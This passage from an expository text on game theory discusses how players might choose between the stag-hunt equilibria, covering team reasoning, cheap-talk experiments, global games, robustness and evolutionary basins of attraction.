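Bacharach also considered groups whose members are not sure that everyone is thinking as a member. Suppose that each hunter is a team reasoner with probability *q* and otherwise plays Hare, and that the group's aim is to maximise the hunters' total payoff. If team reasoners play Stag, the average total is

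8*q*² + 3 × 2*q*(1 − *q*) + 4(1 − *q*)² = 4 − 2*q* + 6*q*².

If they play Hare, the total is always 4, so Stag is better for the group when *q* is above 1/3. A hunter who cared only about their own payoff would play Stag only if *q* were above 2/3. When *q* is 1/2, a team reasoner plays Stag and expects a payoff of 2, although Hare would give that hunter 2.5. Team reasoning can therefore require a sacrifice when the other player's choice is in doubt, which the original case for payoff dominance did not.

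The main objection to team reasoning is that it assumes the collective rationality it was supposed to explain, because the second step simply adds that the players think of themselves as a group. Van Damme and Carlsson make a similar complaint about silent agreement. Defenders of team reasoning largely accept the objection. They reply that standard theory also makes an assumption, that the individual is always the one who reasons and acts, and that which assumption fits is a matter of psychology. Bacharach suggested that people tend to start thinking as a group when they notice that they have a common interest and can only achieve it together, as in a stag hunt.

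The reply is a reasonable explanation of why some people hunt the stag, but it is less useful to a hunter who doubts that the other one thinks this way. That hunter still faces strategic uncertainty, now about which question the other is asking rather than what the other will do.

### Aumann's argument against promises

The obvious way to remove such doubt is to talk. Crawford (1998) reports in *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk* that economists had long supposed that players who talk enough before a game will agree on an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium will be better for all of them. Economists call this communication cheap talk because the messages do not directly affect payoffs and commit nobody to anything. The agreement seems to need no enforcement, since a player who expects the others to keep to an equilibrium cannot gain by leaving it.

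Robert Aumann challenged this view in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990), using the following stag hunt:

| | Stag | Rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Rabbits** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

A player who deviates alone loses 1 if both had planned to hunt the stag and 7 if both had planned to hunt rabbits, so the threshold belief for Stag is 7/8. Farrell and Rabin call the hunters Artemis and Calliope. Suppose Artemis promises to hunt the stag. If she means it, she wants Calliope to hunt the stag too, because she will then get 9 instead of 0. If she secretly plans to hunt rabbits, she still wants Calliope to hunt the stag, because she will then get 8 instead of 7. She would make the same promise in either case, so Calliope learns nothing from it about Artemis's plans. If Calliope was less than 7/8 sure before the promise that Artemis would hunt the stag, she still is,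 and she should hunt rabbits.

The argument depends on the safe option paying more when the other player takes the risk. In the stag hunt with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, for example, a hare hunter gets 3 if the other plays Stag and 2 otherwise. If a hare hunter always gets the same amount, someone who plans to hunt hares gains nothing by misleading the other hunter.

Harsanyi and Selten knew of the argument before Aumann published it. Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, quote a passage from the end of the 1988 book in which Harsanyi and Selten concede that free communication "in itself may not help". They add that anyone who thinks payoff dominance is essential to rationality has to make it part of the definition of rationality from the beginning.

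This large concession also weakens the argument that hunters can reach a silent agreement by imagining what they would say to each other, because an imaginary promise can hardly create more trust than a real one. The remaining defense is to assume payoff dominance as an axiom, which Harsanyi stopped doing in 1995.

### When a promise is believable

Farrell and Rabin reply by distinguishing two properties of a message. A message is self-committing if a speaker who expects to be believed has a reason to do what she said she would. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. When one of the colleagues says which restaurant she is going to, her message has both properties. In a prisoner's dilemma, a promise to cooperate has neither. In Aumann's game, a promise to hunt the stag is self-committing but not self-signalling.

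Farrell and Rabin see merit in Aumann's reasoning, but they suspect that talking would still help the hunters a good deal in coordinating on the stag. They compare the hunters to two firms that could both profit by restricting their output. Even a firm that plans to cheat wants the other to cut back, so a proposal to collude isn't self-signalling either. Yet competition law discourages rivals from discussing prices, and Farrell and Rabin think that common sense and experiments generally support the law.

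Aumann's argument is not decisive. If Artemis promises to hunt the stag, convinces Calliope and then hunts rabbits, she gets 8, whereas she would get 9 by keeping her promise. Lying therefore makes sense only if she thinks there is less than a 7/8 chance that Calliope will act on the promise. Calliope has reason to distrust Artemis only if she suspects that Artemis has such doubts. Whether promises work thus depends on whether both players expect them to. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, describes the two positions as internally consistent and treats the choice between them as a question about behaviour.

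Farrell had earlier built a model in which talk succeeds. As Crawford describes it, one player suggests how everyone should play, and the others believe any suggestion that everyone would rationally follow if they all believed it. If an equilibrium gives the speaker their highest possible payoff, the speaker is certain to get it. In Aumann's game that payoff is 9, so both players hunt the stag. But the model assumes that people believe such suggestions, and Aumann objects that they have no reason to.

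### Experiments with messages

Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1992), in *Communication in Coordination Games*, tested messages in a game to which Aumann's argument does not apply. The safe choice always paid 800 points. The risky choice paid 1,000 if both players made it and 0 otherwise, so it was the better choice only for a player more than 80% sure that the other would make it too. Charness reports that in the last 11 of the 22 rounds, the players never both took the risk without messages. They did so 53% of the time when one of them could announce a choice beforehand, and 90% of the time when both could. A likely reason for the difference is that a single message reassures only its receiver, while the sender still has to guess whether the receiver believed it.

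Clark and colleagues then changed the payoffs so that Aumann's argument would apply. They recruited 160 people at the University of Manchester for eight sessions of ten rounds. In each round, every participant played a new opponent in another room. Half the sessions used the payoffs from Cooper and colleagues' game. In the other half, the safe choice paid 900 if the other player took the risk and 700 if not, so a player who intended to play safe had a reason to encourage the other to take the risk. In half the sessions with each set of payoffs, both players first completed the sentence "I intend to choose", knowing they were free to do something else.

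Participants announced the risky choice about equally often in the two games, 86% of the time in the first and 81% in the second. But when both players announced it, both then chose it 137 out of 148 times (93%) in the first game and only 32 out of 130 times (25%) in the second. Messages raised the share of pairs who reached the better equilibrium from 2% to 70% in the first game, but only from 5.5% to 18.5% in the second. In the second game, they also raised the share of pairs whose players made different choices from each other, from 27% to 47%.

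Clark and colleagues interpret this as support for Aumann, and on the whole it is, with two qualifications. First, the change in payoffs also raised the threshold belief from 80% to 87.5%, so players in the second game needed more reassurance and also had less reason to believe what they heard. The experiment cannot fully separate these effects. Second, the messages in the second game still carried some information. Players who announced the risky choice made it 45% of the time, compared with less than 30% for those who announced the safe choice.

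In a third game, the safe choice paid 900 if both players made it and 700 if the other took the risk, so players had good reason to be honest about their intentions. Their announcements were fairly reliable, but surprisingly, only about half were for the risky choice, and most pairs settled on the safe equilibrium. Clark and colleagues suggest that 900 was too close to 1,000 for players to bother trying for more. Even when communication is credible, people may use it to coordinate on the safer outcome.

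Charness tested Aumann's argument in Barcelona with written messages from only one of the two players. The safe choice paid 80 pesetas if the other player took the risk and 70 if not. The risky choice paid 90 if both players made it. If only one did, that player got 50, 10 or 0, depending on the session, so the risky choice had the higher expected payoff only if the chance of the other player making it was above 67%, 86% or 88%. Participants played ten rounds and were randomly re-paired each round within groups of six.

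In these sessions, senders announced the risky choice 95% of the time, and after such a message, senders and receivers each took the risk in 94% of cases. Both players took it in 86% of all pairings, compared with 16% when there were no messages. When players could communicate, the size of the possible loss made almost no difference. Habitual promise-keeping does not explain these results, because in a prisoner's dilemma that Charness ran as a check, 79% of senders promised to cooperate but only about one in ten of them did.

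Charness also reversed the order of the sender's decisions. Farrell had remarked that Aumann's argument is compelling if the speaker decides what to do before choosing a message, and much less clear if the message comes first. So in some sessions of the middle game, where a player who took the risk alone got 10, senders recorded their choice before writing the message, and receivers knew this. Senders still announced the risky choice 82% of the time, but they had made that choice in only 57% of those cases. Both players took the risk in 38% of pairings, compared with 88% when the message came first.

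In theory the order should not matter, because the sender learns nothing between the two decisions. One plausible explanation for why it does is that a sender who has just made a promise thinks about how the receiver will react, and then sees that keeping the promise is the better choice. If the sender has already chosen, the message can only influence the other player, and its self-serving side is easier to notice. But the evidence for the size of this effect is limited. Only six groups had the sender choose first. Two took the risk almost every time, two soon stopped doing so almost entirely, and two remained mixed. When Charness treated each group as one observation, the results differed significantly from those with the message first, but not from those without messages.

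| Experiment | Who sends messages | Both take the risk, no messages | Both take the risk, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper and colleagues | One player | 0% | 53% |
| Cooper and colleagues | Both players | 0% | 90% |
| Clark and colleagues, safe choice always pays 800 | Both players | 2% | 70% |
| Clark and colleagues, safe choice pays 900 or 700 | Both players | 5.5% | 18.5% |
| Charness, message first | One player | 16% | 86% |
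| Charness, choice first | One player | 13% | 38% |

The Manchester and Barcelona results are hard to reconcile, since both come from games that meet Aumann's condition. Different payoffs don't explain the gap, because Charness repeated the experiment in Barcelona with the Manchester payoffs of 1,000, 900, 700 and 0, and both players took the risk in 84% of pairings. Other differences remain, including paper instead of computer messages, a different group of students, and one sender instead of two. The number of senders would be an odd explanation, because two-way messages did better than one-way messages in Cooper and colleagues' game. None of the three studies compared one-way and two-way messages in a game that meets Aumann's condition.

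The results fit the idea that trust in promises is self-confirming. In Barcelona, people who heard a promise could expect the sender to keep it 94% of the time. That was above even the highest threshold belief, so believing promises was profitable. In Manchester's second game, people took the risk only half the time after both had announced they would, far below the 87.5% needed to justify it, so sceptics were right to doubt the announcements. Aumann's strict claim that promises carry no information in such games is false of both groups. The results support his weaker conclusion that players cannot count on an agreement just because it is an equilibrium.

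### Watching what the other player prepares

In *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?*, Duffy and Feltovich compared messages with information about what an opponent had done in the previous round. Across three games, each led to more coordination and higher payoffs than having neither, and which worked better depended on the game.

In *Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games with Planned Actions and Scouting*, Kuhle (2026) models players who can observe each other's preparations for the present round. Each hunter first packs either stag-hunting gear or nets for small game. Each then sees the other's equipment from a distance and usually identifies it correctly. Finally, each decides whether to go ahead or start again. The hunt begins only if both agree to go ahead. Otherwise they return to the first step, and the delay slightly reduces the value of their eventual catch.

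Being able to look at each other's gear is not enough to change the outcome. If both hunters always prepare for hares, neither ever sees stag-hunting gear, and neither gains by packing it. Kuhle therefore adds small mistakes, like the trembles in Selten's refinement, so that a hunter who meant to hunt hares occasionally packs for the stag. The other hunter can then prepare for the stag every time, refuse to start whenever the partner seems to have packed for hares, and wait for the partner to make a mistake.

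Suppose the payoffs are the usual 4, 3, 2 and 0, a partner packs for the stag by mistake 1% of the time, and scouting is perfect. If each delay reduces payoffs by 0.1%, waiting is worth about 3.64, while hunting hares is worth 2.01. If each delay reduces them by 1%, waiting is no better than hunting hares. For waiting to be better, scouting errors must also be rarer than packing mistakes. If scouting is right 99% of the time, half of the partners who seem to have packed for the stag actually packed nets, and waiting is worth at most 2.

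The same strategy does not work in reverse, because no stag hunter wants to wait for a partner with nets. With these payoffs, the stag equilibrium survives as long as players mistakenly prepare for hares less than a quarter of the time. Kuhle proves that, for any fixed rate of mistaken preparation for the stag, the probability that the players end up hunting it approaches 1 in every equilibrium as scouting becomes more accurate and waiting reduces payoffs less. This result holds even when hunting hares is risk-dominant.

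The result depends mainly on the assumption that each hunter can veto the hunt. Kuhle shows this by allowing either hunter to start the hunt without the other's consent. If there is no penalty for doing so, all three equilibria of the original stag hunt return, however accurate the scouting. A hunter with nets can start at once and leave a partner who packed for the stag with nothing. If the penalty for forcing a start is larger than anything a hare hunter could gain from the hunt, the players again end up hunting the stag.

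With a veto, a hunter who prepares for the stag and sees that the other has packed nets usually loses only a little time. In the original game, that hunter would have lost the day's food, which makes Stag the riskier choice. Kuhle's result therefore applies to a safer game than the one Harsanyi and Selten were trying to solve. It fits a joint venture that cannot begin until both partners have signed, but not a bank run, where any depositor can withdraw without asking the others, even though all would be better off leaving their money in.

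## The case for risk dominance from reasoning under doubt

### Harsanyi's second theory

In *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information*, Harsanyi (1995) gave up the ranking that he and Selten had defended seven years earlier, and no longer favoured an equilibrium for being better for everyone. Instead, he measured how strong an incentive each player has to use each strategy, used these measurements to estimate the probability that each equilibrium will emerge, and chose the most probable equilibrium as the solution.

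A rough version for the stag hunt would measure a hunter's incentive to play a strategy by the share of possible beliefs that make it the best reply. Multiplying the two hunters' shares gives the areas in the square of beliefs, which are 1/9 for both hunting stag and 4/9 for both hunting hare. By this measure, both hunting hare is four times as probable as both hunting stag.

The 1988 theory compared equilibria two at a time, so its comparisons could form a cycle when there were three or more. According to van Damme, the new theory compares all of them at once to find the least risky. Each equilibrium then has a single probability, so cycles cannot occur.

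Payoff dominance also became hard to defend once Harsanyi and Selten conceded that even free communication might not bring it about. With more than two players, applying it to part of a game can lead to an equilibrium that is worse for everyone than another. In an example of van Damme's, player 3 can end the game at once, which gives all three players 1, or let players 1 and 2 choose between A and B. If both choose A, all three players get 2. If both choose B, players 1 and 2 get 3 each and player 3 gets nothing. If they choose differently, nobody gets anything. In one equilibrium, player 3 lets the others play and both choose A, which is better for everyone than ending the game. But once player 3 has let them play, players 1 and 2 would both do better if they both chose B. If player 3 expects them to follow payoff dominance and choose B, player 3 will end the game, and everyone will get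 1 instead of 2.

Without payoff dominance, a theory of rational play has to explain how players get from doubt to a definite expectation. Harsanyi and Selten proposed the tracing procedure for this in 1988. Each hunter starts with a provisional belief about the other and chooses a best reply to it. The hunters then gradually put less weight on these beliefs and more on what the other would actually choose at that stage of the reasoning, until only those choices count.

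In the stag hunt, each hunter first expects the other to play Stag with probability 1/3, so Hare has an expected payoff of 2.33 and Stag 1.33. Both therefore prefer Hare, and the case for it strengthens as each gives more weight to the other's choice of Hare.

The procedure can also settle a disagreement. Suppose hunter 1 begins 80% sure that hunter 2 will play Stag, while hunter 2 thinks there is only a 1/3 chance that hunter 1 will. At first, hunter 1 leans towards Stag and hunter 2 towards Hare. Hunter 1 switches to Hare once the weight on the other's actual choice reaches 1/6, but hunter 2 would switch to Stag only at 1/2. Hunter 1 therefore switches first, and both end up hunting hares.

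### Small errors about the payoffs

The starting beliefs in the tracing procedure are an assumption. Van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, instead derived the players' doubts from their information. In their model, which they called a global game, chance picks the actual game from a class of games, and each player sees that game's payoffs with a small private error, so no player is quite sure of them.

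Van Damme illustrates their theorem with a version of the stag hunt in which the value of hunting hares is a variable, *x*:

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, *x* + 1 |
| **Hare** | *x* + 1, 0 | *x*, *x* |

When *x* is 2, this is the usual stag hunt. We can think of *x* as a measure of how many hares are in the forest, which each hunter estimates by looking around.

If the other hunter plays Stag with probability *q*, Stag yields 4*q* and Hare yields *q* + *x*, so Stag is better when *q* is above *x*/3. Stag is always better if *x* is below 0, and Hare is always better if *x* is above 3. If *x* is between 0 and 3, the game has two strict equilibria. The deviation losses are 3 − *x* for the stag hunt and *x* for the hare hunt, so the hare hunt is risk-dominant when *x* is above 3/2.

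Suppose that before looking around, the hunters think that *x* is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 4. Each then makes an estimate that is off by at most 0.1 in either direction, with every error in that range equally likely and the two errors independent of each other. The hunters can now reason as follows:

1. A hunter whose estimate is above 3 plays Hare, because Hare then has the higher expected payoff whatever the other does.
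2. A hunter whose estimate is exactly 3 knows that the other's estimate is equally likely to be higher or lower. If it is higher, the other plays Hare. The chance that the other plays Stag is therefore at most 1/2, and Stag would need a chance of 1. So Hare is clearly better, and it is still better if the estimate is slightly below 3.
3. Both hunters can work this out, so each now expects the other to play Hare at estimates slightly below 3 as well. The same argument applies at the new boundary and lowers it again.
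4. Stag spreads upwards from 0 in the same way. A hunter whose estimate is exactly 0 thinks there is at least a 1/2 chance that the other will play Stag, and any chance above 0 is enough.

With these errors, the lower boundary of the Hare region moves from 3 to 2.86, then to 2.74 and 2.64. It falls below 2 at the fourteenth step, and the steps get shorter as it approaches its limit of 3/2. A hunter whose estimate is exactly 3/2 thinks there is a 1/2 chance that the other's estimate is lower, and at 3/2 a 1/2 chance that the other plays Stag makes Stag exactly as good as Hare. The Stag region expands upward to the same limit. The hunters therefore play Stag if their estimates are below 3/2 and Hare if they are above it. When *x* is 2, both hunt hares.

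This is surprising, because when *x* is 2 both hunters know that it is well below 3, and each knows that the other knows this. But this is not common knowledge, which would require that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A hunter whose estimate is 2 thinks that the other's could be almost 2.2. A hunter whose estimate is 2.2 would think that the other's could be almost 2.4, and so on until the chain passes 3. Van Damme and Carlsson describe this as the extreme values of *x* having a remote influence on all the values in between. They admit that Rousseau credited his hunters with much less rationality than this.

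Making the errors smaller leaves the boundary at 3/2, but the reasoning takes more steps to reach it. If the errors are at most 0.01, no step can be longer than 0.02, so getting from 3 to 2 takes more than fifty steps. Perfectly rational players can manage this, but few real players would, so the theorem is better evidence about ideal reasoning than about what people do in a laboratory.

### What the theorem adds to the criterion

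The argument avoids the circularity that Colman identified, in which each player has a reason to choose a strategy only if the other can be expected to choose it. It starts from estimates at which a hunter has a reason to play Hare whatever the other does, and each later step relies only on what the hunters have already worked out.

The global-game argument also avoids Colman's objection to 50–50 beliefs. Colman argued that if such a belief justified a choice, the other player could predict that choice, and the belief would then be wrong. In the global game, a hunter with an estimate of 2 is certain that the other will play Hare, because the other's estimate must be at least 1.8. Only a hunter exactly at the boundary has a 50–50 belief, and that belief is correct.

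The general theorem covers any game with two players and two strategies each, and all eight payoffs can be uncertain. As the errors shrink to zero, repeatedly eliminating strategies that cannot be best replies leaves only the risk-dominant equilibrium. The result depends very little on how likely the players think the various payoffs are or on how the errors are distributed. But the players must initially consider it possible that one strategy is better whatever the other player does.

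To see why the sum of two thresholds matters when the players are in different positions, suppose that each player chooses A when their estimate is below a cutoff, and that the two cutoffs can differ. *Monotone Global Games* (Hoffmann and Sabarwal, 2018) restates a lemma from van Damme and Carlsson's work for players who initially consider all values equally likely. If player 1's estimate is exactly at their cutoff, they assign some probability *p* to player 2's estimate being below player 2's cutoff. Player 2, when exactly at their own cutoff, assigns probability 1 − *p* to player 1's estimate being below player 1's cutoff, so the two probabilities sum to 1.

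At the cutoffs, both players are indifferent between A and B, so these probabilities equal their threshold beliefs for A. The thresholds therefore sum to 1 where play changes from A to B, which is the same boundary derived from the axioms.

Hoffmann and Sabarwal also show that the argument needs extreme values at only one end, although later extensions of van Damme and Carlsson's theorem commonly assumed them at both. The reasoning that leads to Hare when *x* is 2 starts from values above 3, so the hunters need not think it possible that Stag is always better. With two players, it is enough that Hare might always be better for one of them. This makes the theorem easier to apply, because a day with so many hares that nobody would bother with a stag is easier to imagine than a day on which hares are worth less than nothing.

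Pease and Whitmeyer point out that the theorem doesn't establish whether the same equilibrium would be selected if the players became more averse to risk. They suggest that in games where the risk-dominant action is also the safer one, such as the stag hunt, the result could probably be extended to players who are unsure about each other's attitudes to risk as well as about the payoffs.

### Rare exceptions that spread

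The same kind of reasoning works even when the players make no errors in estimating a number. *p-Dominance and Belief Potential* (Shin, Rob and Morris, 1995) explains why using two quantities. The first is the *p* in *p*-dominance, the lowest probability of the others playing their part in an equilibrium that makes every player willing to play their own. It is 1/3 for the hare hunt and 2/3 for the stag hunt. The second is the belief potential of the players' information, which measures, roughly, how strong the links are in a chain of doubts like the hunters'. If an equilibrium's *p* is below the belief potential, the reasoning rules out every other equilibrium.

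A hunter just outside the Hare region is almost 50% sure that the other hunter is already inside it. Hare spreads because it requires only 33% confidence that the other will choose it too, whereas Stag would require 67% and so cannot spread at the same value of *x*.

This criterion also applies to games with more than two strategies. Suppose that two players get 5 each if both choose A, 4 if both choose B, 3 if both choose C, and nothing if they choose differently. If a player believes that the other will choose A with probability *p*, the worst case for A is that the other will choose B with the remaining probability. A is then a best reply if 5*p* is at least 4(1 − *p*), so *p* must be at least 4/9. Since 4/9 is below 1/2, doubts like the hunters' would lead both players to choose A.

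In *Refinements and higher-order beliefs*, a survey written in 1997, Kajii and Morris (2020) look for equilibria that survive every small doubt of a certain kind, rather than introducing one kind of doubt and seeing which equilibrium survives. In their model, the players almost always have the payoffs in the table, but there is a small chance that a player is committed, meaning that one strategy is best for that player whatever the others do. An equilibrium is robust if, however these rare exceptions and the players' information about them are arranged, there is still an equilibrium in which the players almost always play as they do in the original equilibrium.

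Kajii and Morris adapt an example from Ariel Rubinstein to show that the stag hunt fails this test. Their payoffs differ from the usual stag hunt's, but the threshold beliefs are the same. Suppose hunter 2 sends hunter 1 a message, hunter 1 automatically replies, hunter 2 replies to that, and so on. Each message has a 10% chance of getting lost, and the exchange stops when one does. Each hunter knows only how many messages they have received.

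The payoffs are always those of the stag hunt, except when hunter 1 receives exactly 50 messages, in which case hunter 1 will play Hare no matter what. The chance of this is about 6 in a million, but it is enough to make both hunters play Hare every time.

If hunter 2 has received 49 messages, hunter 1 must have received either 49 or 50, depending on whether hunter 2's last message arrived. The probability that it was 50 is about 47%, well above the 33% needed to make Hare the better choice, so hunter 2 plays Hare. A hunter 1 who has received 49 messages then thinks there is a 47% chance that hunter 2 has also received 49 and will play Hare, so hunter 1 plays Hare too. The argument continues down to hunters who have received no messages, and it also works upwards from 50.

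A rare commitment to Stag could not spread in this way. Each hunter is unsure which of two neighbouring situations they are in, one of which is a step closer to the exception. Hare spreads only if a hunter is more than 1/3 sure of being in the closer situation, which means it must be more than half as likely as the other. The likelihood can therefore fall by almost half with each step towards the exception, and after ten steps the exception can be nearly 1,000 times less likely than the starting situation. Stag spreads only if the closer situation is more than twice as likely as the other. After ten steps, the exception would be more than 1,000 times as likely as the starting situation, so it would not be rare.

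Kajii and Morris report a more general theorem, which states that an equilibrium is robust if the players' threshold beliefs for it sum to no more than 1. Leaving aside ties, this is the condition for risk dominance in a two-by-two game with two strict equilibria. In such a game, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the only robust one. This result complements van Damme and Carlsson's theorem, which shows that one natural kind of doubt eliminates every equilibrium except the risk-dominant one. Their theorem leaves open whether a different kind of doubt would eliminate the risk-dominant equilibrium.

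The two results strongly support risk dominance in small games. But robustness cannot serve as a general theory of equilibrium selection because, as Kajii and Morris note, many larger games have no robust equilibrium, including some whose only Nash equilibrium is strict.

### Doubts that do not spread

The case for risk dominance depends on how well it describes what players are unsure about. Van Damme and Carlsson themselves give an example in which a different kind of uncertainty rules out neither equilibrium. They take it from Rousseau's story, in which a hare happens to run past one of the hunters.

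In the usual stag hunt, hunting hares is normally worth 2 or 3, depending on what the other hunter does. Suppose each hunter also has an independent 1% chance of coming across a hare so good that they will chase it whatever the other does. A hunter who has not seen such a hare is 99% sure that the other hasn't either. If hunters who haven't seen one normally hunt the stag, this hunter should too, because 99% is well above the threshold of 67%, and if they normally hunt hares, this hunter should do the same. Both equilibria survive as long as the chance of a special hare is below 1/3.

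Whether Hare spreads depends on whether one hunter's information is also evidence about the other's. In the global game, both hunters estimate the same *x*, so a hunter with a high estimate has reason to think that the other's is high too. A hunter who sees a hare run past learns nothing about what the other has seen, so there is no chain of doubts through which Hare could spread. Kajii and Morris prove that every strict equilibrium is robust if the players' types are independent in this way, or if the players are close enough to having common knowledge of the payoffs.

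Van Damme and Carlsson think the right kind of uncertainty to assume depends on the context. This is reasonable, but it weakens the claim that rationality alone leads to risk dominance. Two investors who study the same company are like the hunters who estimate *x*. Two people deciding whether to turn up for a joint project, when either might fall ill, are more like the hunters who might see a special hare.

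### Shared information

In the global game, the hunters begin with only a vague idea of *x*, so they rely almost entirely on their own estimates. The result can change if they also share fairly precise public information. In his lecture slides *Global Games*, Muhamet Yildiz analyses this case with normally distributed errors.

Suppose both hunters read the same notice, which estimates *x* at 2, and each also makes a private estimate. The errors in the notice and in the private estimates all have a standard deviation of 0.1. A hunter whose own estimate is 2.3 will suspect that it is too high and be about 89% sure that the other's is lower. Without the notice, the figure would be 50%. The notice pulls each hunter's expectation of the other's estimate toward 2, so the argument for choosing Hare at high values of *x* no longer extends to lower ones, and both equilibria are possible again.

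In Yildiz's model, there is still a unique outcome for every possible notice if the private errors are small compared with the *square* of the public ones. In this stag hunt, if the notice has a standard deviation of 0.1, the hunters' private estimates must have a standard deviation below about 0.012, so they must be more than eight times as accurate as the notice.

In van Damme and Carlsson's theorem, private errors vanish while public uncertainty stays the same, so this condition is eventually met. But Yildiz shows that if both kinds of uncertainty shrink together at suitable rates, the outcome can be unique without being risk-dominant, and it then depends on what the players expected beforehand. In one such case, where *x* turns out to be 2, the hunters play Stag if the public estimate was below about 0.7. They have seen that there are more hares than anyone expected, but each thinks the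 other is still influenced by the old estimate.

One reply is that risk dominance should matter most when circumstances have changed a lot. Yildiz considers players who do not know how variable the payoffs are, and so do not treat large changes as practically impossible. A player who sees something very unexpected concludes that the world has changed, not that their own estimate is badly wrong, and so expects the other player to have seen something similar. In this model, a risk-dominant strategy becomes the only rational choice after a large enough shock in its favour. Without such a shock, several outcomes may remain possible.

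Players can also end up choosing the risk-dominant strategy without private errors. Yildiz describes a model by Burdzy, Frankel and Pauzner in which everyone can see the payoffs, which drift randomly over time. Members of a large population meet in random pairs to play an investment game. Each can change strategy only at certain moments, so they have to consider what others will do before their next chance to change. If the payoffs move in small enough steps and opportunities to change come often enough, everyone plays the risk-dominant strategy.

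Economists also value global games because a unique outcome lets them predict the effects of a change. In a model by Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin, which Yildiz presents, speculators decide whether to attack a currency whose exchange rate the government has fixed. An attack pays only if enough others join in. When several equilibria are possible, economists cannot use the theory to predict how a higher transaction cost would affect the speculators' decisions. If each speculator instead observes the state of the economy with a small private error, they attack only when the economy is weak enough, and a higher transaction cost makes an attack less likely. But the usefulness of this prediction is not evidence that the model is right, and currency traders have plenty of public information.

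### Games with more strategies

With two players and two strategies, the distribution of the private errors hardly affects the outcome. In *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*, Frankel, Morris and Pauzner (2003) studied larger games in which each player wants to choose a higher action when the others do, as when partners decide how much to invest. They prove that such a game still has a unique outcome as the errors vanish, for any number of players and actions, but that outcome may depend on the exact distribution of the errors.

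Two groups with the same payoffs and almost perfect information could still end up in different equilibria because the tiny errors in their information had different distributions. This is a serious problem for deriving the solution from the payoffs alone, but it does not arise in every game. Frankel, Morris and Pauzner identify conditions on the payoffs under which the distribution of the errors does not matter.

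If the errors concern several aspects of the payoffs at once, there may not be a unique outcome. *Low-Rank Payoffs and Limit Uniqueness in Global Games* (2026) describes Veiel's 2025 theorem that, in a class of two-player games with many actions, uniqueness fails exactly when a particular kind of cycle exists among the players' better replies. The reasoning that spreads from extreme values can then go round the cycle indefinitely instead of settling on one outcome. The 2026 paper shows that no such cycle can arise if a small number of underlying factors determines the payoffs, as might be true of firms whose profits all depend on the state of the economy. For larger games, the case for a unique solution therefore rests on assumptions about both the payoffs and the errors.

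### Can small doubts justify any choice?

A 2007 result by Jonathan Weinstein and Muhamet Yildiz raises a more general difficulty. They showed that a small change in a player's beliefs can make any strategy that is consistent with common knowledge of rationality the only rational choice, provided that each strategy would be the best one under some conceivable payoffs. The new beliefs can match the old ones about the payoffs, about the other player's beliefs about the payoffs, and so on for as many levels as we like, and differ only at some very high level. In the stag hunt, both Stag and Hare are consistent with common knowledge of rationality, so either can become the only rational choice, depending on which tiny doubt is introduced.

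This result is compatible with Kajii and Morris's because the two define a small doubt differently. Kajii and Morris require that, before anyone receives any information, the payoffs are almost certain to be the usual ones. A chain of doubts that led to Stag would break this requirement because it would make the exceptions common, as the example with messages shows. Weinstein and Yildiz require only that one hunter's beliefs be close to the original ones, however rare a hunter with those beliefs might be.

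A defender of risk dominance can reply that the doubts that favour it are more natural, since they can come from rare exceptions or ordinary measurement errors, and no one has to design them to get the result. This reply is persuasive for a theorist who wants to know what usually happens in a population of hunters. It is less helpful for predicting what two particular hunters will do, because no observer could measure their beliefs precisely enough to tell which kind of doubt they have.

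### Consistency

Another objection applies to every theory of selection. Suppose a theory recommends a strategy to each player in a large game, and some of the players commit to their recommended strategies. The others now face a smaller game. It seems reasonable that the theory should still recommend the same strategies to them, since nothing unexpected has happened. Game theorists call this property consistency.

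Van Damme describes a 1996 result by Norde and others showing that a theory that recommends an equilibrium in every game cannot meet this mild condition and still select among equilibria. For any equilibrium of any game, they show how to build a larger game around the original one so that the larger game has only that equilibrium. The theory must then recommend it in the larger game. If the added players commit themselves to their parts, the original game remains, and by consistency the theory must recommend the same equilibrium there.

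In the stag hunt, one larger game leads to Stag in this way and another leads to Hare. A consistent theory therefore has to accept both, as well as the mixed equilibrium. Norde and others prove that the only consistent theory that gives every game a solution and tells a lone player to maximise their payoff is the one that accepts all Nash equilibria. This rules out risk dominance, payoff dominance, and even refinements such as Selten's.

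Supporters of selection can respond by rejecting consistency. In the larger game, the two hunters have no strategic uncertainty if they expect equilibrium play, because there is only one equilibrium. On their own, they have two strict equilibria to choose between, which is the problem risk dominance is meant to address. But this reply is awkward, because a theory based on risk dominance could then prescribe Stag while the other players are still free to choose, and Hare once those players have committed themselves to doing exactly what everyone expected.

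## The case for risk dominance from learning and evolution

In the second case for risk dominance, the players belong to a population whose members meet repeatedly, and they follow simple rules, such as choosing the action that would have earned the highest payoff last time. They need no theory of what a rational opponent would do.

### Basins of attraction

Suppose hunters in a large population meet at random to play the stag hunt. Occasionally, one of them looks at what the others have been doing and switches to the best reply. When more than 2/3 of the population hunts stag, everyone who reconsiders chooses Stag, and the share of stag hunters rises to 100%. When fewer than 2/3 do, the share falls to zero.

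The basin of attraction of an equilibrium is the set of starting points from which play moves to it. Here a starting point is the share of the population hunting stag. The basin of the hare equilibrium runs from 0 to 2/3, and the basin of the stag equilibrium runs from 2/3 to 1. The boundary has the same value as the threshold belief, but it is a share of the population rather than a probability.

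Biologists often use a different rule, the replicator dynamics, in which nobody has to work out a best reply. A strategy spreads when it earns more than the average, because successful animals have more offspring or because people imitate success. In the stag hunt, the share *p* of stag hunters changes at the rate *p*(1 − *p*)(3*p* − 2), which is negative when *p* is below 2/3 and positive when it is above. The population moves more gradually than under best replies, but the basins are the same. In any symmetric two-by-two game with two strict equilibria, the risk-dominant one has the larger basin under both rules.

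A larger basin does not by itself select an equilibrium. A population that starts with 80% stag hunters moves to the stag hunt and stays there, even though the stag hunt has the smaller basin. Basin size would matter if every starting share were equally likely, because two-thirds of populations would then end up hunting hares. But a real population's starting point depends on its history. To get a prediction that doesn't depend on history, a theorist needs something that moves populations from one basin to the other.

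### Counting mistakes

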